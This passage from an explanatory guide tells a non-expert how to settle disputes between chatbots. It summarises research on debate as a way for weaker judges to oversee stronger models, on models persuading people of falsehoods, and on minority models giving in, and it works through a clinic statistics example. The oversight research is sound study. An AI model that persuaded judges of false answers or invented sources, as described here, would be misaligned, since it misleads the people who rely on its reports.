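When models judged the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

Jones and colleagues found that when people had little confidence in their first answer, models persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. This suggests that a non-expert can't rely on false arguments sounding less convincing than true ones. The result doesn't refute the case for debate, because each person faced only one model.

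*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies the situation closest to a user's. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points compared with the first model arguing alone. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

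The combinations that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one failed combination, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. It had started summarising the dispute instead of testing the claims. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a person reading two chatbots' arguments can easily fall into the same habit.

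Long exchanges seem unnecessary. In Elasky's successful combinations, the critic's first statement produced all the gain, and the rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were as accurate after one round as after two, and Khan's judges did no better when they could question the debaters.

### How an exchange between two chatbots differs

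A user who copies replies back and forth between two chat windows is running something much looser than these experiments.

- The researchers usually assigned the debaters opposite answers, exactly one of which was right. Two chatbots can both be wrong, and they may drift into agreement because one of them gives in.
- In the best experiments, software confirmed the quotations. In a chat window, either model can misquote a source or invent one.
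- The researchers limited the length of the arguments, and in many of the experiments the two sides wrote at the same time. In an ordinary exchange one model always speaks second, which Carro and colleagues avoided because earlier work had found that it can favour the second speaker.
- Nobody has told ordinary chatbots that their job is to expose the other side's errors, and the training by self-play that Irving and colleagues had in mind is not part of the user's set-up.

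The manager can correct some of this. She can send both models the disputed point at the same time and ask each for a reply of at most 150 words. She should also ask each for one fact she could look up that would count against its own position. One round is enough. If both models name the same fact, she can stop reading arguments and look it up.

### Asking a third model

A strong third model that hasn't seen the argument can usefully break the tie. Its usefulness depends on its accuracy on questions that have already divided two models, which are harder than average. Suppose that in 100 such disputes the first model is right in 40, the second in 40, and neither in 20. Suppose also that the third model gets 60% of them right, and that half of its wrong answers match a wrong answer from one of the first two. Its answer then matches a correct one 48 times, a wrong one 20 times, and neither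 model's answer 32 times. When two answers match, they are right 71% of the time. That is much better than the 40% from relying on either of the first two models alone, but still wrong in more than a quarter of cases, and shared errors between the models would make it worse.

The manager should ask the third model for its own answer before it sees the other two. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, having instructed some copies to hold a true belief about the subject and others a false one. The copies read a debate and then discussed it. Those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and the majority 5%.

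The discussion didn't favour correct answers either. Minority copies that held the true belief gave it up 26% of the time, while those that held the false belief switched to the true one 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, though with three judges the change could be due to chance. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. A user with several models will probably do best to collect each one's answer without letting them confer.

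In the clinic case, a strong third model would very likely agree with the reviewer, because any good course on medical statistics covers repeated measurements on the same person. Its answer about how many patients came back would still be a guess.

### Checking something outside the models

Some disputes end as soon as somebody looks something up, and most such checks need no knowledge of the subject.

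| Check | How to do it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve a citation | Paste the reference number (the DOI, for a journal article) into the registry's search page, and compare the title and authors | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Find a quotation | Search the original document for six or seven consecutive words | Whether the passage means something else in context |
| Run a test | Give the program an input for which the right output is already known | Whether it works on other inputs |
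| Recompute a figure | Redo the sum with a calculator or spreadsheet | Whether it was the right sum to do |

The user learns more from a failed check than from a successful one. If a quotation isn't in the document, the model got it wrong, but finding it there doesn't show that the argument built on it is good.

In a small 2026 simulation, a program's rejections were more reliable than its acceptances. The program started each citation at 100 points and deducted points under fixed rules, for example for an old source, a suspect website or the vocabulary of conspiracy theories. It rejected any citation that fell below a threshold. Of about 100 citations, 52 were fabricated. The program rejected 19 of those and none of the genuine ones. But it accepted the other 33 along with all 48 genuine citations, so acceptance raised the chance that a citation was genuine only from 48% to 59%.

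The fakes were artificial, and the rules looked only at surface features. A user who opens each source tests them more strictly than that program did, because an article that doesn't exist can't be opened. The asymmetry remains, though, because rules catch only the faults somebody anticipated. An invented health claim on a respectable-looking page broke none of the rules.

Outside checks also help a user choose between whole replies. If all of one model's quotations appear in the document but two of the other's don't, the second model's remaining claims deserve less trust. The second model could still be right about the disputed point.

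### Asking an expert

An expert can judge the objection itself, which no other option allows. But experts cost money and may take days, so it makes sense to use the models to narrow the question first. A statistician might need an afternoon to answer "Can you review this analysis?" but only ten minutes to answer "I have 1,000 visits from 350 patients in each period. Should the test allow for repeat visits, and does that change the conclusion?"

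An expert who answers only a narrow question will correct the p-value and may never hear about the record-keeping. The manager should therefore attach the original analysis, say where the data came from, and ask whether there is anything else the expert would want to know. She also needs an expert on the point in dispute, since a doctor who knows the clinic well may know no more than she does about correlated visits. If the decision is easy to reverse, such as keeping the reminders for another three months, she may reasonably decide not to ask anyone.

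### Resolving the clinic dispute

The models disagree about whether repeat visits matter. The manager can't judge that from statistical theory, but she can count the patients in her appointment system. It shows that 350 different people made the 1,000 visits in each period, with nobody in both. The author's defence that each appointment is a separate chance to attend doesn't address the repeat visits by the same people.

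Counting shows that there were repeat visits. How much they matter also depends on how alike one patient's visits are. Statisticians express this as a within-patient correlation. At 0, one missed visit says nothing about the same patient's other visits, and at 1 each patient misses either all of their visits or none. Suppose it is 0.3, and that every patient made the same number of visits. The correction then goes as follows:

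1. **The original test.** Over both periods together, patients missed 210 of 2,000 visits, or 10.5%. If nothing had changed, the gap between two groups of 1,000 independent visits would typically vary by √(0.105 × 0.895 × 2/1,000) = 0.0137. The observed gap is 0.03, and 0.03/0.0137 gives a test statistic of 2.19. The p-value is 0.03.
2. **Visits per patient.** 1,000/350 = 2.86.
3. **The design effect**, the factor by which repeat visits inflate the variance: 1 + (2.86 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.56. The 1,000 visits in each period carry about as much information as 640 independent ones.
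4. **The corrected test.** The typical variation grows by the square root of 1.56, which is 1.25. The test statistic falls to 2.19/1.25 = 1.75, and the p-value rises to 0.08.

The result is no longer significant at the customary threshold of 0.05. The reviewer's objection was right, and it changed the headline.

The 0.3 is an assumption, so the manager should see how much depends on it:

| Within-patient correlation | Test statistic | p-value |
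|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.12 |

The p-value passes 0.05 at a correlation of about 0.13. A model that can run calculations could estimate the true correlation from a list of visits with a code for each patient. The correction would be larger if some patients made many more visits than others. It would usually be smaller if the same people had attended in both periods, because each patient would partly serve as their own comparison.

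The manager can follow every step with a calculator. She still has to trust the formula for the design effect, but that is much less to trust than a whole critique, and she can look it up in a textbook.

A debate, a third model's vote, a recomputed p-value and a count of patients would all miss the third flaw, the changed recording rule. It comes up only if the manager mentions it unprompted or a model asks how the clinic collected the data. That is why the review request suggested earlier invites questions that only she can answer.

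Suppose the reviewer asks, "Did staff count missed visits the same way in both periods?" She remembers that reception used to count same-day cancellations as missed visits and then stopped. She finds 20 such cancellations in the second period, so under the old rule patients missed 110 visits after the reminders began, not 90. The rate fell from 12% to 11%, and even the uncorrected test now gives a p-value of about 0.48. Two thirds of the improvement came from the change in counting, and the rest could easily be chance.
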